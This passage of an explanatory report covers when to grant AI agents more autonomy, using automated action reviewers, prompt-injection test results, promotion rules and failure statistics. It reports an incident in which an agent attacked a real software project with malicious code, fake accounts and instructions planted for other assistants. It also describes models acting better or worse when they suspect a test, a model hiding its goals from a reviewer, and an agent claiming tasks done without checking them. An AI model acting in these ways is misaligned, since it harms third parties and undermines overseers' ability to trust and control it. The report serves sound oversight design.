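The 0% is weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without it, which left the scanner and the reviewer almost nothing to stop. Codex's figures are better evidence of the value of a second layer, since successful attacks fell by about 70%, from 137 to 42 out of 720. The sandbox may account for part of that drop, because Full Access removes both the sandbox and the review.

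Anthropic paid for the test and came out ahead, but it discloses several limits. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the web through its own browser software, so the test didn't include either company's built-in browser protections. Trajectory Labs had also refined the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

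In a separate two-week project, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across the old and new attacks, the share that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as miss rates in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

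### Limits of automated review

A reviewer that reads only a command can't determine what the code behind it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks with the same request and command. The command runs a tool that is destructive in one task and harmless in the other. Reviewers that relied on the text tended to block both or neither.

Their own system first runs the command in an isolated container, gives a reviewer model a short report of the effects, and then keeps or undoes the result. It blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the destructive tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. When the same reviewer model had the whole conversation but no report of effects, it wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. The method works only for effects that stay inside the container, so the storage company can't use it to rehearse deleting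 a disk at a cloud provider.

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic advises users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations, and to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's red teams, which attack the system to find weaknesses, found cases where Auto-review wrongly approved commands. OpenAI is working on those cases but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

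Trębacz and colleagues also state that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its goals. Such a model's requests may look harmless, and the reviewer gets no information about what happens inside the sandbox. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning. Anthropic also treats monitoring of reasoning as a complement to auto mode. Auto mode's reviewer ignores the agent's reasons, so it can catch a harmful action even if the agent gives an innocent explanation, but it can't catch a harmful plan whose individual actions look harmless.

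### Whether a person still oversees the agent

With an automated reviewer, no person reviews most individual actions before they happen. OpenAI acknowledges this in its post's title with the words "without synchronous human oversight". People still control the reviewer. They can set the sandbox, edit the rules, choose which actions need human approval, and read the logs afterwards.

An automated reviewer can oversee an agent better than a tired engineer approving forty prompts a night, provided that somebody reviews its policy. Codex and Claude Code both come with default policies, and a user who never opens them leaves both the policy and the approvals to the vendor. Codex users have to choose Auto-review, since the user is the reviewer by default, but most Claude Code users now get auto mode unless they change the setting. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying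 questions, so the user loses some chances to correct it on matters unrelated to safety.

A second model is a better check than the agent's own judgement. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. But the two models often come from the same company and may share misunderstandings. In the version of Qwen Code that Yang and colleagues tested, one model did both jobs. A reviewer also has only the information in its input, whereas an engineer might remember that the accountants open a certain disk every spring, even if nobody wrote it down.

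Human review of finished work is shrinking as well. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to reverse. With Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a team can specify how many people must approve a change to each part of its code and where Claude may approve. By default, auto mode stops an agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved. A team that relaxes the review of both actions and results may end up with no person checking either, even though each decision looked reasonable separately. Counting incidents is also a slow way to notice a mistake like the accountants' disk, which might not cause an incident for a year.

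Mistakes are hard to find by reading the logs. In the example with 10,000 actions, auto mode blocks about 48 a day, and only about 8 of those blocks are correct. An engineer who reads the list of blocks will mostly find harmless actions and may soon stop reading. The overeager actions it missed are among the more than 9,900 that went ahead. If she checked 50 of those at random every day, she would expect to find one overeager action about every four months. She would do much better to check only the actions that could cause permanent damage, which for the storage agent are the deletions.

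The storage company can also test the reviewer before relying on it. During the attended month, the reviewer could judge every proposed deletion in shadow mode while the engineer makes the real decisions without seeing its verdicts. The decoy disks that test the engineer would also test the reviewer. If it approves a decoy that she refuses, the company has found a gap in the written policy or in the information the reviewer receives, and can fix it while she is still there to block bad deletions.

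## How much evidence justifies more autonomy

By the end of the attended stage, the storage company has a log of what its agent proposed, what the engineer decided and what happened afterwards. The company must then judge whether that log justifies letting the agent act without her. Some frameworks describe the standard only in words. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) requires "convincing" confirmation that a medical AI system behaves safely before it can take a limited direct part in clinical work. Two careful doctors could read the same record and disagree about whether it is convincing. Setting a numerical rule also takes judgement, but people make that judgement before they see the results, and others can check whether they followed the rule.

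### The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule

The Digital Apprentice, a framework Weber and Taneja published in 2026, contains such a rule. An agent has a separate tier for each skill, which is roughly an action class.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does | The storage agent's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe only | Watch people work and form guesses, with no output | Carries on as usual | It reads the tickets in which engineers clean up disks |
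| L0, sandbox | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft | It lists disks, and an engineer marks the list |
| L1, draft | Produce outputs that will run if approved | Approves each one before it has an effect | It proposes a deletion, which runs when she agrees |
| L2, autonomous | Do the work alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in for exceptions | It deletes at night |

The move from Pre-L0 to L0 needs only a person's authorisation after an agreed number of sessions. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate. The system divides the agent's outputs for one skill into consecutive, non-overlapping windows of N outputs. The correction rate ρ of a window is the fraction of its outputs that a person had to correct. If an engineer corrects 3 of 50 proposed deletions, ρ is 0.06.

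An agent moves up a tier when it meets these conditions:

- **C1, improvement:** ρ is lower than it was k windows earlier. Weber and Taneja set k to 3.
- **C2, few remaining corrections:** ρ is at or below a fixed threshold.
- **Q1, quality:** if the organisation has a validated way to score outputs automatically, a set proportion of the window must reach an acceptable score. Without a validated scorer, this condition drops out.
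- **Authorisation:** a named person has approved the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

The agent cannot promote itself. The system demotes it without waiting for human approval when the correction rate rises above a separate limit, or when the agent's inputs look too different from those it has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent has to meet the whole promotion rule again, with a new authorisation.

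Read strictly, C1 would never promote a faultless agent, because an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago cannot need fewer now. C1 is also sensitive to luck. If each window holds 50 outputs, an agent whose true correction rate stays at 5% will still appear to have improved about 41% of the time. Requiring the rate to be no worse than before would solve the first problem and still catch an agent that was clearly deteriorating.

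C2 can fail when an agent is tested repeatedly. Suppose the threshold is 4%, or at most two corrections in a window of 50. An agent with a true correction rate of 10% will pass in about 11% of windows. Over ten windows, it has about a 69% chance of passing at least once. The person who authorises the promotion should therefore see all ten windows, not only the one that passed.

Weber and Taneja give no values for N or for the thresholds, and their pilot did not test the rule. It used 40 to 60 prompts for each condition and had one AI model score another's writing on six qualities, such as whether the advice was actionable. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had learned a professional's methods and style. This is evidence that the drafts improved, but no agent in the pilot moved up or down a tier, so nobody knows whether agents that pass the rule go on to do well alone.

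### What belongs in the record

Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record for each action class, because a combined correction rate can hide a serious weakness in one of them. If the storage agent makes 950 quarantines without error and gets 5 of 50 backup deletions wrong, its failure rate is 0.5% overall but 10% for backup deletions.

For each proposal, Jarmak would record the action, the level of autonomy at the time, the reviewer's decision, any change she made, the result, and any later reversal, because each affects the count of successes. Suppose the storage agent proposes 100 quarantines. The engineer approves 80 unchanged, corrects and then approves 10, refuses 6, and does not review the last 4. Three of the 80 turn out to be wrong when a department asks for its disk back. A dashboard that counts every action completed without an error message as a success will show 90 out of 90.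 But the engineer approved 77 of the 100 proposals unchanged and they turned out to be right.

Each action also needs its own definition of success. A restart command can finish without an error even though the service never becomes healthy again. An agent's own report that it has finished is even weaker evidence. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) analysed 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code, but for 186 of them (57.8%) it had run no check between the edit and the claim. Some of the checks for the other 136 may have failed, because the analysis detects only that a check ran, not whether it passed. The developer may also have tested some of the work by hand, which the logs would not show. A log of requests can also overstate what the agent did, since 40 of its 3,548 attempted edits never succeeded.

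The storage company can avoid this by reading the cloud provider's inventory after each run. If the agent's log lists forty quarantined disks and the provider lists thirty-eight, the company should trust the provider's count.

### Where the 95% threshold comes from

Two proposals for promoting agents use a threshold of 95%, but for different quantities. Jarmak cites a 2026 practitioner article by Priya C that proposes roughly 95% unmodified approvals as a starting policy, and notes that the article reports no measurement to support it. Khan and Kumar K S propose that at least 95% of agents' claims to have finished something should have a check behind them before the agents may run in teams and build on one another's work. The share in their own data was 42.2%, and no experiment shows that teams of agents become safe at 95%.

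For the storage agent, 95% accuracy would be a poor standard. If it handles 50 disks a night and gets 5% wrong, it averages two or three mistakes a night and has a 92% chance of making at least one. The same rate might be excellent for suggesting wording in a document.

A percentage also means little without the number of cases. In Jarmak's example, nine unmodified approvals out of ten and ninety out of a hundred both give 90%. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to almost 100% with ten cases, and from 82% to 95% with a hundred.

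### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the storage agent has handled n disks without a failure. The figures below come from a calculation made for this report, not from a published study. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that each has the same probability p of failure, and that someone would have noticed any failure.

If an agent has probability p of failing on each run, independently of the others, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably plausible after n clean runs is the one at which such a streak would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

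| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of a failure in a night of 50 actions, at that rate | Time to collect at 50 a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% | 1 night |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% | 6 nights |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 60 nights |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 600 nights |

The failure rates are upper limits, not best guesses. An agent with 300 clean runs may fail far less than 1% of the time, and a company that has also seen it do well in replay has good reason to think so, but the 300 runs alone don't prove it. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent that handles 50 disks a night would get about 18 wrong a year. Those mistakes would be a nuisance if the disks were only quarantined, and much worse if nobody could restore them.

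To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the company needs about 300 runs with no failures, or about 470 with one failure. An engineer who finds a failure will probably also change the agent's instructions to prevent a repeat. That is sensible, but the earlier runs then come from a slightly different agent, so counting them toward the total is lenient.

The weakest assumption is that the disks are independent cases, since one department names and uses its disks in much the same way. If the 300 disks belong to 30 departments and the agent is either right or wrong about a whole department, the company has seen only 30 independent cases, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 10%. The problem is extreme when a disarmed agent lists the same forty disks every night for a month, because the repeated listings are not independent cases.

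### Correcting for a reviewer who misses things

The rule of three also works only if somebody notices every failure. If the reviewer catches only a fraction c of them, a failure shows up in the log with probability p × c, and the limit becomes about 3/(n × c). The last two rows of the table below use the catch rates of Anthropic's paid testers, which were 13.6% overall and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

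| Share of failures the reviewer catches | Highest plausible failure rate after 300 runs without a correction | Runs without a correction needed to rule out a rate above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 50% | 2.0% | about 600 |
| 13.6% | 7.3% | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 20% | about 6,000 |

This calculation also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch any failure and that the failures she misses never come to light in another way. Both assumptions are too simple, because some wrong disks are obvious and a broken report may expose others within a day. The engineer may also do much better than Anthropic's testers. But the table shows that 300 approvals can be compatible with an agent that gets one disk in five wrong. Weber and Taneja accept that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend occasionally planting errors to find out.

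A few careful checks can provide more evidence than many quick approvals. In the attended month, the engineer approved 200 quarantines. If she catches 13.6% of mistakes, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%. Suppose a second engineer picks 30 of the 200 at random, investigates each thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. Those 30 checks alone lower the limit to 9.5%, and at five minutes a disk they take two and a half hours. Sixty clean checks would lower it below 5%.

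Decoys also make the existing approvals more informative. If the engineer catches all 20 decoys, her catch rate is probably above 86%, and the 300 approvals are nearly as strong evidence as they seemed. This holds only if the decoys resemble the agent's real mistakes. A disk that is plainly in use is easier to spot than one the accountants open once a year. For mistakes of the second kind, her catch rate in an attended month may be close to zero, in which case even a large number of approvals would be little evidence that the agent avoids them.

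### Actions that no record can clear

A company should choose its tolerable failure rate before it starts counting outcomes. Jarmak suggests working out the smallest increase in failures that would make more autonomy unacceptable, then estimating how many observations it would take to detect that increase. If the company could never collect that many, Jarmak argues, the action's local record cannot justify more autonomy, even if every outcome so far has been clean.

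Suppose the storage company could tolerate one permanent loss of important data every ten years. By the rule of three, it would need about thirty years without a loss to show with 95% confidence that losses are rarer than that, however many disks the agent deletes each night. A vendor could accumulate thirty years of records in eleven days by pooling a thousand customers. But those customers would have different disks, instructions and habits of reporting losses, so the pooled record would be better evidence about the vendor's software in general than about how the agent would perform in any one company's accounts department.

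Jarmak proposes a permanent approval floor, a set of irreversible or far-reaching actions that always need a person's authorisation, however well the agent has performed. Jarmak's own systems restart services without asking, but need confirmation every time they delete recursively, delete a branch or overwrite code history. Azure SRE Agent has an even stricter floor, blocking delete commands in every mode.

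The company can require approval from both a person and the automated reviewer. If it had to choose, the floor's reliance on people would be a decisive objection, because people did far worse than the automated reviewer in Anthropic's experiment. A floor that covers only a few actions, such as the monthly emptying of the quarantine, also produces few requests, so the engineer isn't answering her fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. A floor that covered every deletion would bring back the forty prompts a night and the careless approvals that came with them.

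An approved action can still go wrong if the agent's login allows more than the approval covered. Jarmak therefore recommends restricting the login as well, so that a mistaken approval for one disk cannot lead to the loss of others.

The engineer who authorises a promotion also has to understand what she is permitting. Jarmak cites a controlled study by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which a limited understanding of an agent's behaviour made people reluctant to automate more, even as the agent became more capable. Jarmak would test this understanding by having the engineer predict which resources an action will affect and explain how she would undo it, before she sees the agent's answer. If she expects a deletion to leave the backups intact and it removes them, she isn't ready to let the agent do it without supervision, however good its record is.

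### When the agent or its work changes

These calculations are valid only if the agent's unsupervised runs resemble its supervised ones. That can stop being true if the agent changes, even if no one has removed the supervisor.

Jarmak holds that a record describes one combination of model, instructions and surrounding software, and that changing any of them reopens the question of how much autonomy is justified. Shajari similarly holds that an agent that learns while it works should not automatically keep its old permission, because it may rewrite its own instructions or save new skills while its name and login stay the same.

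Taken literally, this would make promotion almost impossible in some jobs. At five disks a night, the storage agent needs 60 nights to handle 300 disks, so a company whose vendor replaces the model every few months would keep starting over. But a new model doesn't invalidate all the earlier evidence. The login and the quarantine command depend on ordinary software, which the company can retest in an afternoon. The new model may choose disks differently, so the company can replay the 300 saved cases through it and compare its decisions with the known outcomes. Khan and Kumar K S propose replays of this kind after an upgrade, with automatic demotion if the results get worse. If engineers have used the same 300 cases to improve the instructions, though, the agent may do better on them than on new disks, so the company should withhold some cases from the engineers until the final test.

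The work can change while the agent stays the same. In one of Shajari's examples, a company has tested a trading agent under certain assumptions about how prices move and how easily it can buy and sell. A severe disruption makes those assumptions false. The agent's model, strategy and tools are unchanged, but the evidence for letting it trade alone no longer applies. Shajari would cut the size of its trades, require approval for each one or restrict it to recommendations until the evidence applied again. The storage company might face the same problem if it bought a firm whose disks follow different naming rules.

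When Weber and Taneja switched the requests to a new topic in the Digital Apprentice pilot, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930. But the score for practical advice fell to 0.770, and the score for staying within safe limits fell to 0.870. A company that watched only the average might have missed these larger drops. The scores come from one AI judge and about 40 prompts, so the exact figures mean little.

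### When a model misjudges whether its actions are real

An agent may also behave differently because it believes its actions aren't real. A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how this can go wrong.

UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the conditions were deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, decided to attack through a real open-source software project unrelated to the challenge. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's coding assistants with planted instructions.

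These attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. In its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the institute counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these cases, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed it on 28 July because of unusual data transfers.

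During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. An agent on a long job periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers added facts to the summary from just before the malicious submission, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with another program generating simulated internet responses. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

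After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, which stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in three models, all from Anthropic.

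These experiments were very different from disk cleanup. The agents had a hacking task, their safeguards were off, and the instruction not to attack appeared in a summary, where a user would not normally put it. The experiments also compared what a model says with what it does, not attended runs with unattended ones. They are still a good reason to leave interviews out of a promotion record. If the storage company asked its agent whether it would ever delete a disk that somebody needs, even a thoughtful and correct answer would be poor evidence of what the agent would do while trying to finish a job unattended at night.

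An agent's written reasoning is not a dependable substitute either. When models attacked, their reasoning explicitly addressed the possible harm in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Mythos 5's reasoning often included the claim that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human developers who use coding assistants keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can mislead a monitor by making a harmful action look acceptable.

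### Good behaviour in a test

If models can mistake reality for a test, they can also recognise a test and behave better in it. Opus 5.5, a more recent Anthropic model, did not attack in this comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be evaluating it. They can't tell how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion.

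Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This is a reason not to assume that an upgrade will behave at least as well as the model it replaces. But when Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their July scenario with GPT-6 Astra, it recognised the simulation so often that they left its results out. A model may attack in a simulation because it knows that the people in it aren't real.

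Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that the situation was simulated. Some models also write this in real use. A company that follows this advice will sometimes hold back an agent that would have behaved well, but that seems acceptable because the opposite mistake would let an agent act on real systems as if they were simulated.

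Good behaviour in a test deserves less credit if the agent can tell it is being tested. The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much less. If the agent recognises 90% of its trial runs as trials and is careful only in those, only 30 of 300 clean runs are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from 1% to nearly 10%. If it recognises every trial, the clean runs set no limit on that rate. Nobody has measured what share of trials an agent recognises in a routine job such as the storage agent's, and it may be very low. Twenty worthless disks named "test-01" to "test-20" would reveal a test immediately, but real inventories and tickets give the agent little reason to suspect one, which is another advantage of running it in shadow mode on live data.

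### Why Pegasus AI Studio has not promoted its agents

Thareja and colleagues had to make this decision for Pegasus AI Studio, their platform for scientists. They describe three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the agent makes the changes but needs the user's confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

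Studio runs at "approve". The agent may read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. It must ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter its own permissions. It must also ask before it submits any computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of action to "autopilot". One candidate is resubmitting a failed computation after a repair, but they say this would require evidence that the agent can do it reliably without human correction, which they don't have yet.

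In one of their published cases, the agent helped to reconstruct the first image of a black hole. Two runs failed because some software packages were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. Final runs in three other projects completed 350, 127 and 86 jobs. Counting by job, one could claim 618 successes in a row and, by the rule of three, a failure rate below 0.5%.

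But the jobs in one run share the same software and the same repair, so they are not 618 independent tests of the agent's judgement. Each test is a repair followed by a resubmission. If each project counts as one success, there are four, and four successes leave a failure rate of up to 53% plausible. Even this estimate is generous, because it leaves out earlier attempts. The black hole project failed twice before it succeeded, and the run with 127 jobs was its project's fourth. Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves, and Studio's users so far have mostly been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

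Studio now collects better data. For each failed run, it records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether a new run followed and how that run ended. After the new run, it asks the user only whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem, and it limits how often it asks so that people don't learn to dismiss the question. This links each repair to its outcome, including repairs that failed. Thareja and colleagues had not yet collected any answers when they published their paper.

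Their refusal has a cost, since a computation that fails at midnight waits until a scientist confirms the next attempt. It is still the right decision on four cases. What their policy lacks is a number. They don't specify how many repairs would be enough or what failure rate they would accept, so the eventual promotion could depend on how patient everyone feels that month. The storage company could write its own rule before the record exists:

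> The head of the web team may let the storage agent quarantine the team's disks without asking once the agent has quarantined 300 different disks under the current model and instructions, with every mistake counted. A second engineer must also have investigated 60 of those disks, chosen at random, and found none that anyone needed. The engineer who approved the quarantines must have caught at least 18 of 20 decoys. Emptying the quarantine always needs an engineer's approval.

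The 60 investigations would show that the agent probably gets fewer than one disk in twenty wrong. That is a weak guarantee for deletion, but it may be enough for quarantine, which an engineer can undo.

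## Running alone, and taking autonomy back

Suppose the storage agent has earned permission to quarantine the web team's disks without asking. On its first night alone, it will still run into situations nobody planned for, such as a disk with no recorded owner or a block from the automated reviewer. During the day it would ask the engineer, but at two in the morning it can only use permission somebody gave earlier. The company therefore also has to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers a question.

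### Rules for unanswered questions

Products use four main rules, sometimes in combination. The table applies each one to the disk with no recorded owner.

| Rule | What the storage agent does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | Ends the night's run | The rest of the list waits a day because of one disk |
| Deny, at once or after a time limit | Leaves the disk alone and carries on with the others | Nobody may notice that it asked |
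| Queue for later | Saves the request for the morning | The request may be out of date by then |
| Continue by a safer route | Looks for another way to do the job, such as labelling the disk for review | The new route may be a way around the refusal |

Silence should never count as permission, because the gate would then open whenever the engineer was asleep.

Anthropic applies the strictest rule in its own testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task makes sense because a model that is trying to escape may try again.

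Claude Code also has a "don't ask" mode, which immediately refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt, including the agent's own questions to the user. Anthropic recommends it for automated jobs where someone has listed the permitted actions beforehand. By contrast, a ChatGPT scheduled task may need approval to send a message or change data in another service, in which case it pauses until the user reviews it, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

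A queue works well for a request that will still make sense in the morning. Old requests should expire, and the harness should check a disk again before it acts on a late approval.

Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, mostly follows the fourth rule. After a block, the agent looks for a safer path and is instructed not to try to get around the block, so a false alarm doesn't end a long job. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops deciding alone. Anthropic describes this limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want.

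What happens at the limit depends on how the session started. In March 2026, Claude Code handed the decision to a person, or terminated the process if there was no screen on which to ask. Anthropic's current documentation describes different behaviour:

- If a user is at the keyboard, ordinary approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.
- In a scheduled task on Anthropic's servers, a prompt appears in the run's session and waits until someone answers.
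- If a script started the run and there is no way to prompt anyone, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent keeps working.

So a scripted run no longer ends at the limit. There is a reasonable case for this, because Anthropic finds that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems, and ending the run would stop many harmless jobs. But it also removes the cap on how many times an agent can try. Auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's published test. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, an agent would get at least one past the reviewer 43% of the time with three attempts and 84% of the time with ten.

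Real attempts aren't independent, and most agents probably do something harmless after being blocked. The calculation is still a good argument for capping the number of blocked attempts in any job that can do permanent damage. A company that runs its agent from a script can have the script count blocked attempts and end the run after the third.

The storage company can set different rules for different problems. The agent could skip a disk with no owner and add it to the morning's questions. If its login has expired, it should stop, because the company doesn't want it looking for another login. If the reviewer blocks a quarantine as unauthorised, the agent should leave that disk alone for the night rather than look for another way to quarantine it.

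### What scheduled agents can do today

Several products now run agents on a schedule, and they differ in what the user fixes beforehand.

| | What the user sets up | What happens when an action still needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on Anthropic's servers | Code repositories, network access, outside services | Auto mode decides most cases, and a few prompts wait for the user |
| Claude Code, on the user's computer | A folder, a permission mode, saved approvals | The run stalls until the user answers |
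| Codex automations | A sandbox and a list of commands allowed outside it | The action fails |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Instructions, a schedule or trigger, connected apps | The task pauses |

The limits on a Claude Code task in the cloud come almost entirely from the set-up, since the user doesn't choose a permission mode. By default, the task can reach a fixed list of internet addresses. The list includes cloud providers' APIs, so if the storage agent had a login that allowed deletion, it could send delete commands without anyone widening its network access. The list doesn't restrict services the user has connected, such as Slack, because their traffic runs through Anthropic's servers.

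The saved instructions start the work, but Anthropic doesn't count them as consent to particular actions during the run. When the task runs, the system can verify only that someone with access to the account saved those words earlier. The storage company therefore can't override auto mode's default ban on deleting stored data by adding "you have my permission" to the instructions, and presumably still needs a written exception in the reviewer's policy. Text that arrives with a trigger, such as the body of an alert, gets even less trust. Claude receives it labelled as untrusted data, with a warning not to follow any instructions in it unless the saved instructions say to.

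A run is marked "succeeded" if the session ended without reporting a failure, even if the network blocked every request. An engineer who checks only the status each morning might not find out for weeks that her agent has done nothing.

For tasks that run on the user's own computer, Anthropic suggests a short attended stage in which the user starts the task by hand, watches for permission prompts and selects "always allow" for each. Later runs then skip most of the prompts, and the user can review and revoke these approvals in a panel. This is a sensible way to find out what the agent will ask for, but a poor basis for trust, because the user grants each permission after seeing the action once, to keep the job from stalling rather than because the agent has a good record.

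Timing can also go wrong on a personal computer. If the machine sleeps through a scheduled run, Claude starts one catch-up run when the machine wakes, so a nine o'clock task may run at eleven at night. The storage agent might then quarantine disks in the middle of the accountants' working day instead of at two in the morning. Anthropic advises users to put time limits in the instructions, but for anything important, having ordinary software check the clock would be safer.

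Codex automations rely on the sandbox. OpenAI's *Automations* says that they run without asking for approval where the organisation's policy allows this, and that actions outside the sandbox fail. If an administrator has forbidden the never-ask setting, the automation falls back to the approval behaviour of the user's selected mode. OpenAI recommends trying the instructions by hand first, then reviewing the first few scheduled outputs. A few outputs may be enough to notice that the instructions are unclear, but not to show that the agent is reliable.

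### A network agent in production

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) gives the fullest account of an agent system that has gone through a staged rollout. The system repairs faults in a cloud provider's network. The paper calls the operator only "a major cloud provider", but Malik works for Microsoft Azure Networking. One agent classifies each incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks that it worked.

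The system has five trust levels:

- **Level 0, advisory:** the agent suggests an action and a person carries it out.
- **Level 1, supervised:** the agent acts after a person approves.
- **Level 2, monitored:** the agent acts alone and a person reviews the result afterwards.
- **Level 3, autonomous:** nobody is involved, but only for approved categories of incident.
- **Level 4, self-improving:** the agent can also revise its own procedures in light of the results.

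Promotion depends on how often the agent resolves incidents correctly without help, how long it takes, how often it acts wrongly or unnecessarily, how often the system has to roll back a change, and how often people override it. The agent must meet a threshold for all five measures throughout a minimum period.

A trusted agent still has hard limits. Before each repair, the system estimates the blast radius, meaning how much would be affected if the repair went wrong. It checks which services and customers depend on the device, whether there is enough spare equipment to cover for it, and whether other work under way could make things worse. If the estimate is over the limit, the system blocks the repair and passes it to a person. Other limits cover how often the agent may act and how many devices it may work on at once. The system also saves each device's configuration before changing it,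 and restores it automatically if checks after the repair fail.

Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents alone for well-understood kinds of failure, in minutes rather than hours. It acts unnecessarily in under 5% of cases. None of these mistakes visibly affected customers, and no action went beyond its predicted blast radius.

These are good results, but they are hard to check because the paper omits the number of incidents, the thresholds and the figures for each trust level. By the rule of three, seeing no visible harm in 300 incidents would leave a harm rate of up to 1% plausible, while seeing none in 30,000 would lower that limit to 0.01%. The network serves millions of customers and probably has many incidents, so 30,000 is easier to believe than 300. The 90% also applies only to failures that people already understood well, and the system hands unfamiliar ones to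 an engineer.

The 5% is perhaps the most useful figure for other companies. An agent that acts unnecessarily in up to one in 20 cases has mediocre judgement by a careful engineer's standards. It apparently did no visible damage, though, because each mistake was small and the system could reverse it. Malik requires every action to be reversible. The case therefore supports letting the storage agent quarantine disks on its own, but not letting it delete them.

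### Why demotion should be automatic and promotion should not

Malik's system uses circuit breakers to reduce the agent's autonomy automatically. If the agent fails too often on one category of incident within a set time, it drops to a lower trust level for that category. If failures spike across all categories, the whole system can fall back to level 0. Frequent overrides by engineers trigger an automatic review, which may also lead to a demotion.

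Demotion has to be automatic because an agent that runs alone can go wrong when nobody is there to demote it. A mistaken demotion also does less harm than a mistaken promotion, which can cause data loss. If the storage agent loses its permission on a false alarm, some unused disks cost money for another day or two. Five bad quarantines in one night are reason enough to stop the agent, but promoting it takes hundreds of good ones.

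Malik describes promotion as automatic too, which seems a mistake. Overrides also become rarer when engineers stop checking, so an automatic rule could promote the agent because the engineers were careless. A person who authorises a promotion, as the Digital Apprentice requires, can ask whether they were checking. The mistake may be smaller than it sounds, since someone presumably has to approve the "approved categories" of level 3.

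On a large network with hundreds of incident categories, a manager who has to sign off each promotion may start signing without reading, as anyone might when faced with too many prompts. Promotions are much rarer than actions, though, and if there are still too many to read, the company could promote fewer categories at a time.

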